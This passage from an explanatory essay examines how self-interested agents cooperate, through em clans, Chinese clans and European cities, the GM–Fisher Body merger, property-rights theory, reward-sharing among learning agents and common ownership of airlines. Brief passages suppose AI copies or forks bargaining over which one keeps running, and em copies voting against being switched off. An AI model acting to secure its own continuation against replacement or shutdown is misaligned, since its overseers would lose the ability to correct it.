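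A better contract would give the em less reason to run away. The cost of hardware is roughly proportional to an em's speed, and Hanson expects a typical working em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. Slowing it to human speed would cut its cost to about a thousandth. A clan could promise retirement at human speed to any member that loses its job, and a million retired ems would cost only about as much as a thousand workers. Selfish ems might accept Shulman's training experiment if the unsuccessful copies retired instead of dying. Retirement would still be risky. Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two, so a retired em might experience only a year or two of life before the society that supports it changes completely.

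Ems might also keep the contract because they don't mind ending. Hanson expects them to feel this way about spurs, and since spurs do most of the work, much of the em economy would then depend on something close to the willingness Shulman describes. But losing an hour of memories is much easier to accept than losing a separate life of several years, and Hanson says it is unclear how quickly copies would come to see each other as different people. The more ems rely on this attitude to keep their contracts, the less we can learn from those contracts about strictly selfish agents.

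The contract may also fail to cover what happens. In the same comments, Hanson called clans a best case for an organisation that its members control, because the members are so similar. Another reader agreed that they are similar but replied that their interests could still diverge. Suppose the clan has to learn an important new technology. The cheapest plan is for one member to learn it and for the clan to switch off all the others and replace them with copies of that member. A superorganism would carry out this plan at once, but if the clan's members share control evenly and want to live, they will vote against it. Their similarity doesn't help, because each wants to be the one that stays, as with the two identical programs whose computer had room for only one.

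### Clans and corporations in China and Europe

Hanson has also argued from history that future societies would hold copy clans back. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, another Overcoming Bias post, he points out that family clans gave farming societies a powerful way to cooperate, and that industrial societies suppressed them. Industry needed people who would move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, all of which strong clans discouraged. Em firms and cities would have similar reasons to be wary of relying on any one clan, even if its members cooperated perfectly with each other.

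The economists Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, in *The clan and the corporation* (2017), compared these two ways of cooperating over the last thousand years. In China, people relied on clans, groups of families descended from a common male ancestor, for poor relief, schooling and protection. In Europe, they relied more on corporations such as self-governing cities, whose members came from many families. Clans could enforce cooperation easily because their members felt strong obligations to each other, whereas cities needed formal enforcement but could draw on far more people.

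An early version of the work, Greif and Tabellini's *The Clan and the City* (2011), turns this into a model. Each person lives with their clan or in the city, and decides whether to contribute to a shared fund there. Suppose everyone starts with 1 and contributing costs 0.3. "Clannish" people get 0.4 worth of satisfaction from contributing to their clan, so they do it without enforcement. "Generalists" get only 0.2 from contributing, wherever they live, so they need enforcement. If the city catches 20% of those who don't pay and takes everything they have, a generalist who cheats keeps 0.8 on average. One who pays does better, with 0.7 left plus 0.2 of satisfaction. Clannish people in the city get no satisfaction from paying, so they are better off cheating.

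Now suppose there are ten families of equal size, half of each family are generalists who live in the city, and enforcement costs the city 0.6. Counting each family as one unit of people, the city collects 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and has 0.9 left after enforcement. A clan whose clannish half all contribute collects 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Even if everyone in the family contributed, the clan would collect only 0.3, too little to cover the city's kind of enforcement. In the model, each arrangement also encourages the values that support it, so two societies that start with slightly different values can end up very different.

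The historical record broadly fits the model. According to the 2012 version of *The Clan and the City*, the share of China's population living in cities of more than 10,000 people stayed between 3% and 4% from the 11th to the 19th century, while Europe's rose from about zero to 10%. Within Europe, cities spread earlier where family ties were weak. The first version also found that modern Chinese counties with stronger clans tend to be less urban. But these correlations can't establish which came first, because in the model clans and city life each weaken the other.

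The evidence on when Chinese clans formed is also thin, and comes from a collection of about 1,000 family genealogies. Greif and Tabellini acknowledge that nobody reported how the collection was sampled, that it is unclear why these genealogies survived, and that some founding ancestors may be fictional. Greif and Tabellini's dates complicate Hanson's story too. Large kinship groups had already declined in most of Europe by the 10th century, largely because the Church restricted marriage between relatives, so industry did not have to suppress them there. In China, clans revived after the economic reforms of 1978, during a period of very fast growth. Families still control some very large American firms, such as Cargill.

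*Two Paths to Prosperity* (Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini, 2025) supports Hanson's worry about innovation more directly, arguing that extended kinship hindered innovation in China. In an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist (2026), Joel Mokyr said that almost none of the innovations in Joseph Needham's history of Chinese science date from after 1400. Mokyr describes European guilds and universities as groups of people who shared an objective instead of an ancestor. But Chinese clans had been spreading since the Song dynasty, which began in 960, and China produced sophisticated clocks in the 11th century, so clans and invention coexisted for some time. The 2012 paper was more cautious, allowing that clans and cities could support comparable outcomes.

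The comparison only partly applies to ems. Human clans were at a disadvantage because they were small, and em clans need not be. Hanson expects groups of about a trillion ems. If 1,000 clans divided such a group equally, each would have a billion members. A clan of that size could afford its own courts, police and schools. It would still lack variety, since all its members began as the same person, with the same talents and weaknesses. Even a superorganism would have to hire or trade with outsiders for work that needs other kinds of mind, and those outsiders would not share its values and would want a contract.

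## General Motors and Fisher Body: contract, part-ownership, then merger

A clan that needs outsiders' skills can hire their firm under a contract, buy part of the firm, or buy all of it. The American carmaker General Motors (GM) tried all three with Fisher Body, a Detroit car-body maker run by six brothers. In 1919 GM signed a ten-year supply contract and bought 60% of Fisher Body's shares, and in 1926 it bought the rest. Economists have used the case since 1978 to test theories of when a contract is enough and when one firm has to own the other, but they disagree about what happened.

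### The terms of 1919

In November 1917, GM agreed to buy most of Fisher Body's output at cost plus 17.6%. It soon wanted more control over its supplier. Closed bodies, which have a fixed roof and windows, were starting to replace open ones, and GM didn't know how to make them. William Durant, GM's president, tried to hire four of the Fisher brothers, but they would not leave the family business. By mid-1919, Ford had placed a very large order with Fisher Body, and investors in Cleveland were negotiating to set up a new company with the brothers. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, concludes that GM bought its shares in Fisher Body mainly to secure the brothers' knowledge.

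The economist Ronald Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, pieced together the agreement of September 1919 from the exhibits of a later antitrust trial. Its main terms were:

- **Supply.** GM would give Fisher Body as much of its closed-body business as Fisher Body could handle, until 1929. Fisher Body could still work for other carmakers.
- **Price.** GM would pay cost plus 17.6%, and no more than other customers paid for similar bodies.
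- **Shares.** GM bought 300,000 new shares at $92 each, or $27.6 million in all.
- **Control.** For five years, four trustees would vote GM's shares, two from each side, and they could act only unanimously. GM named 7 of the 14 directors and 2 of the 7 members of the committee that ran operations.
- **People.** The brothers would stay for five years and receive 5% of the net profits on top of their salaries.

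A lawyer at the trial called this arrangement a "trial marriage", and Lawrence Fisher agreed. GM was entitled to most of Fisher Body's profits but could not tell the brothers what to do. *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois, 2018) therefore describes the 60% stake as non-controlling.

### The hold-up story

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian made the case famous in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). To serve GM, Fisher Body had to build plants beside GM's factories and make dies (the tools that shape metal panels) for particular GM models. Other carmakers had little use for either. Once Fisher Body had spent the money, GM could have threatened to buy elsewhere unless Fisher Body lowered its price. This is an example of hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner after it has made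 an investment worth little outside the relationship.

The ten-year contract protected Fisher Body by tying GM to it. It also left GM with a single supplier that might raise its prices, so the two sides agreed on a price formula. But the formula rewarded high costs. If Fisher Body spent an extra $10 on labour or transport, GM had to pay an extra $11.76, and Fisher Body kept the $1.76 difference. According to the 1978 account, the brothers exploited this when demand for closed bodies rose sharply, using too much labour and too little machinery and refusing to put their plants next to GM's. GM found the situation intolerable and bought the company.

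*The holdup game* (2020) quotes Coase's recollection that this example attracted little interest until a 1987 conference, where he questioned hold-up as a reason for mergers. By the 1990s it was in the textbooks.

### What the records show

Coase found that Fisher Body had put its new plants next to GM's, sometimes at GM's expense. He found no evidence of deliberately inefficient production, which would also have hurt Fisher Body's business with other carmakers. GM also kept promoting the Fisher brothers, adding Fred to its board in 1921 and two more in 1924, which would be odd if they were cheating the company. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise found trust rather than opportunism before the merger.

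In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) accepted much of this for the years up to 1924. By Klein's own count, 12 of the 14 assembly plants that Fisher Body added in that period were near GM factories. Klein now argued that the contract had worked well for five years before breaking down in 1925. GM's output had grown by about half between 1919 and 1924, then more than doubled in two years. Closed bodies rose from 43% of the industry's sales in 1924 to 72% in 1926. As a result, Fisher Body's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled.

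The conflict was over one plant. GM wanted Fisher Body to make Buick bodies beside the Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. Fisher Body preferred to keep making them in Detroit, 57 miles away, and GM had to pay for the extra transport and handling, plus the 17.6%. Alfred Sloan, GM's president at the time, testified in the 1950s that the Fisher brothers had been unwilling to invest in plants beside GM's, and that buying the rest of the company was "a must".

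Freeland agrees that the dispute contributed to the merger but does not consider it a hold-up. The Detroit plant was by far Fisher Body's largest and also served Chrysler, so moving would have been expensive and might have lost the company other customers. The contract gave the brothers another good reason to hesitate. A plant finished in 1926 would have had only three years of guaranteed orders, after which GM could have demanded lower prices. Klein concedes this danger but argues that Fisher Body could have asked for a longer contract, and instead used the existing one to improve its bargaining position.

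Freeland also doubts that the price formula was still in force, because a well-known history of GM reports that the two companies replaced it in 1924. Klein checked the letters that the history cites and found that they covered only the Fisher brothers' employment. In a May 1926 letter, Fisher Body's directors told shareholders that the 1919 contract was still running and had been "exceedingly profitable". Freeland had pointed out that this letter does not list which terms survived, but Klein seems to have the better evidence.

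### Why owning 60% was not enough

The trustees' power over GM's shares in Fisher Body ended in October 1924. Freeland argues that from then on GM could have stopped any hold-up by voting its 60%. Klein replies that GM may still have been limited to half the directors, and that the other shareholders might have sued if it had broken a contract that was very profitable for them. Sloan testified that GM always had to respect the outside shareholders, who held 40%.

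From 1924 the Fisher brothers' pay came mainly from a GM share plan, which Freeland thinks removed their motive to cheat. Klein calculates that the plan gave them only about 1.6% of GM, while they owned about 20% of Fisher Body. How much this difference matters depends on how they might have cheated.

Suppose Fisher Body spends $1 million on needless transport. GM pays Fisher Body $1,176,000, so Fisher Body makes an extra $176,000 in profit, and the brothers get $35,200 of that through their Fisher Body shares. GM gets back 60% of that profit, so it loses $1,070,400 overall, which costs the brothers about $17,100 through their GM shares. Their net gain is only about $18,000.

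Suppose a new plant would cost Fisher Body $5 million and save GM $8 million. The brothers would bear $1 million of the cost through their Fisher Body shares. GM would gain $5 million after bearing 60% of the cost, but the brothers' share of that gain would be only $80,000. Their shareholdings therefore gave them little reason to waste money on purpose and a strong reason not to build at Flint. These incentives fit the records better than the 1978 story does.

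### What survives

GM and Fisher Body did have a dispute over one large plant, though the claim that Fisher Body generally built its plants far from GM's is wrong. The merger settled the dispute after the contract had failed to. Fisher Body's directors recommended GM's offer on 17 May 1926, and GM completed the purchase on 30 June. The new plant in Flint opened in November, and the Detroit plant closed in 1927.

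Whether this was a hold-up depends partly on the definition. Klein's definition covers any use of a contract's gaps to capture the value of a partner's investment, even if nobody breaks the written terms. On this view, Fisher Body was in effect demanding a payment before it would adapt, and received it in the purchase price. By Freeland's figures, GM did pay a premium, giving $136 million of its own shares for stock that the market valued at $92.3 million. But GM had other reasons to pay one. It wanted the brothers' knowledge and Fisher Body's whole capacity, and it had begun changing its models every year, so body and chassis designers had to work together closely.

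Benjamin Klein's later work makes the hold-up harder to believe. Coase attacked the story again in 2006, alleging, according to *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), that Klein had made it up to fit the theory. Klein's reply dated the hold-up to 1922, as the economist Peter Klein reported in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007). Benjamin Klein had previously said the contract was working well at that time. A hold-up in 1922 also can't have been caused by a jump in demand in 1925. Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, built a model in which rising demand explains both the early contract and the later merger, but this only shows that the explanation is consistent.

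Goldberg (2008), in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?*, argues that no court would have enforced the contract, because Fisher Body had not really promised anything in return for GM's business. If so, GM and Fisher Body kept to the contract because they needed each other.

Klein explains the five good years in much the same way. Fisher Body could have exploited the contract from the start, but it would have lost more than it gained when GM refused to renew. If exploiting the contract gains 20 and losing GM's future business costs 50, the agreement holds. If the market changes so that the gain is 60 and the loss 55, the agreement fails. Klein concedes that growing demand should raise both numbers, so it is not obvious why the gain would overtake the loss. One suggestion is that GM had come to depend so heavily on closed bodies that Fisher Body could threaten its whole business.

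### Still six brothers

After GM and Fisher Body merged in 1926, the people involved still had their own goals. The Fisher brothers became very rich from the sale, but they lost their fortune in the Depression and had to sell their GM shares. In 1934 they threatened to leave together unless GM gave them a chance to recover their losses. GM's managers gave in, and the brothers received options to buy 100,000 GM shares at $40 each.

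Freeland calls this the real hold-up. The brothers had kept their division so separate that, eight years after the merger, few others at GM understood the body business. Klein doubts that it was a hold-up, because no contract obliged the brothers to stay and, having sold their shares, they needed a new incentive to do so. He also values the options at only about $1.1 million.

Either way, GM still had to bargain with the Fisher brothers after buying them out. In the kind of merger Dai describes, the successor would take over the brothers' knowledge, and the brothers would no longer be there to threaten to leave.

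### What ownership does

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase argued that people form firms instead of buying everything from each other because using a market is costly. They have to find out prices and negotiate contracts, and a manager who can give instructions avoids some of these costs. But managing gets harder as a firm grows, so the firm stops growing when one more task would cost as much to manage inside as to buy outside. Coase thought long-term contracts could usually handle the problems created by specialised equipment. For example, A. O. Smith, another of GM's suppliers, made car frames with machinery designed largely for GM, and the two firms worked together for decades without merging.

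Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) explained firms through team production, in which it is hard to tell who contributed what. Suppose ten partners share their income equally. A partner who slacks off saves effort worth 1 and reduces the team's income by 5, but his share of that loss is only 0.5. All ten therefore slack off, and each ends up 4 worse off. They could instead appoint a monitor who pays them fixed wages and keeps whatever is left, which gives the monitor a reason to catch slackers.

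Monitors and managers have their own aims too. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) studied managers who own only part of their firm. A manager who owns all of it and spends 100 on a lavish office bears the whole cost. After selling 60% of the shares, the manager bears only 40 and is likely to spend more. Investors expect this, so they pay less for the shares or insist on audits. Both the waste and the audits are agency costs.

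The people in a supplier are as selfish after it becomes a division as they were before, so none of this quite explains what changes. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), argued that a merger changes who holds the residual control rights, which are the owner's rights to decide what happens to an asset when no contract settles the matter.

Suppose an investment costs 30 and yields 50, but only if the investor can use a certain machine. The parties can't describe the investment precisely enough to put it in a contract. If someone else owns the machine, the investor has to bargain over the 50 after spending the 30. An equal split would give the investor 25, a loss of 5, so the investor doesn't invest. An investor who owns the machine keeps all 50 and gains 20. A merged agent would also invest, because it compares only the 50 with the 30.

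Ownership does as well as a merger in this example because only one party has an investment to make. The result changes if A and B can each make such an investment and both need the same machine. If A owns it, A invests and B does not, for a total gain of 20. If B owns it, the roles reverse. If they own it jointly and each can veto its use, neither invests. A merged agent would make both investments and gain 40. Separate agents do best to give the machine to whoever has the more valuable investment to make, but then the other party does not invest.

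Klein thinks this theory puts too much weight on machines. Even if GM had owned every press and die, it might still have been unable to make an independent Fisher Body move to Flint. Once GM employed the brothers, it could tell them where to work. But the events of 1934 show that an employer has much less control over employees when only they know how to do the job.

### Locking assets in

A corporation can also prevent its members from splitting up the coalition. In a partnership, a partner who leaves may be able to force the others to break up the business to pay out that partner's share. A corporation is a separate legal person that owns its assets, as Langlois (2026) explains in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*. Shareholders can sell their shares but can't withdraw what they put in, and their personal creditors can't seize the firm's assets. The law has to provide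 this arrangement because the members could not create all of it by contract without the consent of every creditor that any of them might ever have.

Suppose three selfish agents each contribute a machine worth 100 on its own. Together the machines are worth 450, so each agent's share is worth 150. If one agent takes its machine back, the combined value of the other two agents' shares falls from 300 to 200. They would pay up to 100 to prevent this, so every agent has a reason to threaten to leave, and any agent with a good enough offer elsewhere can do so credibly.

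When the assets are locked in, a member that wants to leave sells its share for about 150 and the machines stay together. The others lose nothing, so they have no reason to pay the member to stay. The lock also helps when one member grows stronger than the rest, because that member still can't withdraw its machine.

This brings the coalition closer to a full merger, but the members still exist, vote and receive income. A selfish agent might accept that even if it would never hand everything to a successor. It would lose control of its machine, though, and a majority of the other members could use the machine to benefit only themselves. The Fisher brothers protected themselves against GM's majority with the trustees and the equal split of directors. If Klein is right about the board, that protection is also partly why GM couldn't just order Fisher Body to build a plant at Flint.

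Selling shares can also bring in an unwelcome partner. GM's managers worried that the brothers or their backers might sell the remaining 40% to an unfriendly buyer. They may have been thinking of Durant, who had once used Chevrolet's shares to regain control of GM and had lost the presidency in 1920. The corporation also could not lock in the brothers' knowledge, because a corporation can lock in only what it owns.

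### What AI may change

AI could make that kind of knowledge much easier to own. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, applies Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory to a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. As long as only the manager can hold this knowledge, the manager should own the café. Ownership gives the manager a stronger reason to learn, because it provides something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail.

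If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own it together with the café. The best arrangement then depends on how much the cafés gain from central direction and how well a manager could do alone. In the model, λ is the number of times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. The fraction of the one-café yield that the manager could get without headquarters is α. Central ownership is certain to be better when

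λ > 1 + 3α

For example, if a manager alone could get a fifth of the yield, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the yield by more than 60%. It may also be better when coordination adds less than that.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they say the early evidence is largely consistent with this. But much of the research they cite on rising concentration dates from 2020 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's AI. Their model also assumes that the two managers can never team up without headquarters. This is reasonable for a café chain, but AI agents might easily team up on their own.

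Dai goes further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Large firms have advantages such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If a firm's workers were all copies of one AGI and loyal to the chief executive, it would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values, including monitoring and office politics. The copies would not need explicit utility functions, which merging utility functions would require. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy, and thinks some countries may nationalise their industries to bring this about.

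Dai's argument depends on the copies' loyalty, because a firm staffed by self-regarding copies would have agency costs like any other. Even loyal copies may find it hard to share what they know. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that a unified AI would no more need contracts and property than the two halves of a brain do. Commenters replied that each copy can hold only so much information at once and needs the details of its own job. If copies keep learning as they work, they may also change so much that one can't easily pass a skill to another. Hanson raised a similar problem for superorganisms.

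AI might also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Another chapter for the NBER volume, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), cites Grossman and Hart and Alchian and Demsetz. It also cites research on reputation, repeated dealings and programs that can read each other's code, all ways for separate agents to keep agreements without a common owner. On Coase's reasoning, firms will grow only if AI cuts the cost of managing work inside them by more than it cuts the cost of buying from others. GM might not have needed to buy Fisher Body if the two companies could have cheaply agreed in 1919 on who would pay for a plant that outlasted their contract.

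## Rivals that own parts of each other

GM's stake in Fisher Body meant that GM gained when Fisher Body did well, but the Fisher brothers owned too little of GM to care much about how it did. Two agents can avoid this imbalance if each gives the other a share of its payoff. Firms can do this by owning parts of each other, which is called cross-shareholding. Under common ownership, the same investors own parts of several rival firms, which may give the firms a similar reason to cooperate even without an agreement. Neither arrangement requires anyone to build a successor or give up control of their own decisions.

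### How large a share is enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, agents A and B get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose A and B agree beforehand that each will give the other a fraction *s* of its payoff.

- If B cooperates, A ends up with 2 by cooperating and 3(1 − *s*) by defecting.
- If B defects, A ends up with 3*s* by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

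In both cases, cooperating becomes as good as defecting when *s* reaches 1/3, and better above that, so A doesn't need to trust B or predict what B will do. When both cooperate, the two transfers cancel out and each agent still has 2. Each also keeps control of its own moves, so the arrangement is worth as much to it as an enforced contract that costs the same to run. The agents only have to observe each other's payoffs, whereas a contract that pays for particular actions needs somebody to observe those actions.

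At *s* = 1/2, each agent gets half the total whatever happens, so both want exactly what a merged agent with equal weights would want. One third is enough in this game because an agent that defects gains 1 and the other loses 2. More generally, if one agent would gain *g* from an action and the other would lose *h*, the first agent will refrain when *sh* is greater than (1 − *s*)*g*. Shares of one half therefore prevent every action that causes a loss larger than the gain, while shares of one third prevent only those where the loss is more than twice the gain.

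This difference matters in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose A discovers a way to gain 1.5 at a cost of 2 to B. A merged agent would pass it up. If A and B instead each own a third of the other, A goes ahead, because its share of the gain is 1 and its share of the cost is only about 0.67.

Firms that swap ordinary shares need larger stakes, because some of what each firm pays out comes back to it through its stake in the other. If two firms each own half of the other, the outside shareholders of the first end up with two thirds of its profit and one third of the second's. So firms have to swap half their shares to get the effect of *s* = 1/3.

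### Learning agents that share their rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated the smallest share of their rewards that agents must transfer to each other to make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains an agent 1 and cooperating gives the other agent 3, so each needs to give away a quarter of its reward. With the payoffs they chose, the share is a third in two other standard games, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

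Agents in larger groups have to give away more of their payoffs. Suppose there are three agents, and each one's cooperation produces a benefit of 3, split equally between the other two. Each agent then has to give away two fifths of its payoff, split equally between its partners. With ten agents and the same benefit split among the other nine, each has to give away three quarters. Sharing with the right partners can reduce this. If each of three agents can help only the next one in a circle, a quarter is enough, provided that each agent gives that share to the neighbour whose choice affects it.

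Willis and colleagues also assume that agents can make binding agreements and that payoffs come in a currency everyone values equally. The second assumption is a problem for some self-regarding agents, because an agent can sign over a fifth of its income but not a fifth of its survival. Exchanging shares would help an agent like GPT 5.6 Sol and a fork of it cooperate over credits, but would do little to settle which of them keeps running.

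*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures these thresholds in more complicated games by training small neural networks as agents in simulated worlds. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, seven agents pick apples. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agent spends time cleaning a river. The agents first learned to play for themselves. The researchers then made them share more and more of their rewards, and repeated the training five times in each world.

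The selfish agents in Commons Harvest soon ate everything. When each agent gave away 67% of its reward, the group's total averaged 295. At 71%, the average jumped to 540, and giving away more didn't raise it further. In Clean Up, the threshold was between 71% and 75%.

In a full merger, each of seven agents would give away 86%. These figures are further from that than they seem, because each agent divides what it gives away among six others. An agent that gives away 71% counts each of the others' rewards at only 0.4 of its own. In the two-agent game above, agents that exchange thirds count each other's rewards at 0.5.

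Sharing also changed how the agents divided the work. In one Clean Up run, three agents had been cleaning the river only until apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and got all its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

In a third world, Externality Mushrooms, red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. This world was therefore not a dilemma, though the researchers had expected selfish agents to eat red mushrooms and neglect green ones. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the group's total, perhaps because it made the advantage of eating green mushrooms harder to learn.

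The thresholds depend partly on how the agents learned. Agents that had only played alone needed slightly less sharing to cooperate than agents that first had to unlearn selfish habits. Removing the conflict of interest also did not make the groups well coordinated. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared everything still collected less than one agent playing alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if six of them had stood in an empty corner. A merged agent that controlled all seven could have moved six of them there.

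The researchers imposed the sharing, so the experiments don't show whether agents would agree to it. Nor could any agent refuse to pay.

### What a firm owes its shareholders

A company's managers act for shareholders who may also own parts of other companies. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, proposed that managers maximise a weighted sum of shareholders' returns from all their holdings. This resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum, with the shareholders as the original agents and the firm as the successor.

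The result is a profit weight, which is how much a firm counts a rival's profit relative to its own. A weight of 0 means full rivalry, and a weight of 1 means the firm behaves as if the two had merged. Suppose investor *i* owns a fraction *aᵢ* of firm A and *bᵢ* of firm B, and has influence *γᵢ* over A's managers. In the form that Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, gave the idea, A's profit weight on B is

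λ = (*γ*₁*b*₁ + *γ*₂*b*₂ + …) / (*γ*₁*a*₁ + *γ*₂*a*₂ + …)

The numerator adds up how much A's influential investors gain from B's profits, and the denominator adds up how much they gain from A's profits. Economists usually assume that an investor's influence is proportional to its shares, so that *γᵢ* = *aᵢ*.

Under that assumption, small stakes can have large effects. Suppose a fund owns 10% of A and 10% of B, and thousands of tiny investors own the rest. The tiny investors' terms are negligible, so λ is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1, and the firms act as if they had fully merged. If A's founder owns another 20% of A and none of B, A's λ falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. B has no such founder, so it still gives A a weight of 1 and would hold back while A competed hard.

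In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculated these weights for every pair of firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, mainly because investors diversified and put more money into index funds, which hold all the companies in an index. Most of these pairs are not rivals, so the average is a better measure of how similar the firms' owners are than of how much competition has weakened. Differences in how concentrated each firm's shareholders were, as with the founder in the example, accounted for between a third and a half of the variation in the weights.

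Backus and colleagues doubt that managers really follow the formula. If the fund in the example held 10% of A and 20% of B, A's weight on B would be 2, and A's managers should want to give A's money to B. By this reasoning, more than a tenth of S&P 500 firms would have been moving profits to other companies by 2017, which Backus and colleagues find unrealistic. They also know of no model of shareholder voting that implies influence is proportional to shares. The formula is probably better at showing which firms have a stronger reason to hold back than at predicting how much they hold back.

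### The effect on customers

Nobody outside the Prisoner's Dilemma suffers when the two agents cooperate, but firms also have customers. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell the same product. If they sell *Q* units in total, the price is 12 − *Q*. Selling one more unit brings in the price, but also lowers the price of every other unit by 1. A firm that sells *q* units therefore loses *q* on its own sales and costs its rival another *q*, which it counts at λ. It keeps expanding until the price equals *q* + λ*q*. With two identical firms the price is 12 − 2*q*, so each sells

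*q* = 12 / (3 + λ)

In the table below, the customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

| Profit weight λ | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

A profit weight of a half already gives the firms about four fifths of what they could gain by merging. At a weight of 1, the firms gain 4 in total and their customers lose 14. Arrangements that help selfish agents cooperate can therefore leave everyone else worse off. A rival with different owners would limit the damage. In a simulation, Backus and colleagues found that adding one such firm greatly reduced the effect of common ownership on prices.

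### The dispute over air fares

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu looked for this effect in US air fares in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (2017; revised version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2018). The big airlines have many of the same owners. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines together held almost half of its shares, and all seven were also among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest.

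Azar and colleagues used a 10% sample of US tickets from 2001 to 2014 and treated each pair of airports as a separate market. For each route, they combined the airlines' market shares with their profit weights. If two airlines each carry half the passengers and give each other a weight of 0.5, the measure is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5 = 2,500 points. The average route had about that many by the end of 2014. Under American merger guidelines, regulators presumed that a merger would increase market power if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market.

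The main test followed the same airline on the same route over time. Fares were about 3% to 7% higher on the average route than they would have been with separate owners. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, so growing demand probably wasn't pushing up the fares.

A second test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which had little to do with airlines. Combining their portfolios increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. The differences between these routes implied that common ownership as a whole was raising fares by 10% to 12%, and that the purchase itself had raised them by about half a per cent.

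Fares could have risen without the owners asking anyone to raise them. Azar and colleagues suggest that managers prefer not to compete hard and do so only when a shareholder pushes them, which a fund that owns shares in every airline has no reason to do.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) argued in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* that ownership had nothing to do with the result. The measure multiplies profit weights by market shares, and market shares can change together with fares for many other reasons. The correlation with fares remained when they replaced the real ownership data with made-up data and kept the real market shares. It disappeared when they used real ownership data and made-up market shares.

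They also questioned how much control the shareholders had. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and shareholders may have little say over a bankrupt company. Allowing for this made the correlation much weaker. It was no longer statistically significant when they assumed that investors influence managers by threatening to sell their shares instead of by voting. But Azar and colleagues had already tried leaving out the quarters with a major bankruptcy, and their estimates had barely changed.

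In *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, Azar and colleagues replied that the test with made-up data was faulty. The test was supposed to hold market shares fixed, but the made-up measure was strongly correlated with them. The correlation arose automatically because the data do not cover the same airlines on every route in every quarter.

The reply weakens the best argument against the original finding, but the finding has another problem. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, point out that the measure comes from a theory in which firms choose how much to sell, as in the example above. If firms compete by setting prices, comparing prices with this measure can suggest an effect, positive or negative, where none exists. Airlines choose both their capacity and their fares, so it is hard to say which theory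 fits them. The test based on BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors is the most convincing evidence, since BlackRock did not buy the company for its airline shares, but the test relies on the same measure.

### Owners who use their influence

A group of states led by Texas is suing BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they used their shares in competing coal companies to make the companies produce less. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states allege that this raised coal prices and Americans' energy costs. In May 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement in the case, their first in a federal court on what common shareholdings mean for competition law. That August, Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reported that the judge had let most of the claims proceed, which does not settle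 whether they are true.

Other rules discourage funds from using their influence. In October 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, decided not to charge the same three companies over a shareholder revolt at ExxonMobil in 2021. But it warned that such campaigns could put the companies' status as passive investors at risk, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). That status lets them file shorter reports on their holdings. A fund that wants to keep it has to be careful about influencing managers, so its shares may matter less than the profit-weight formula assumes.

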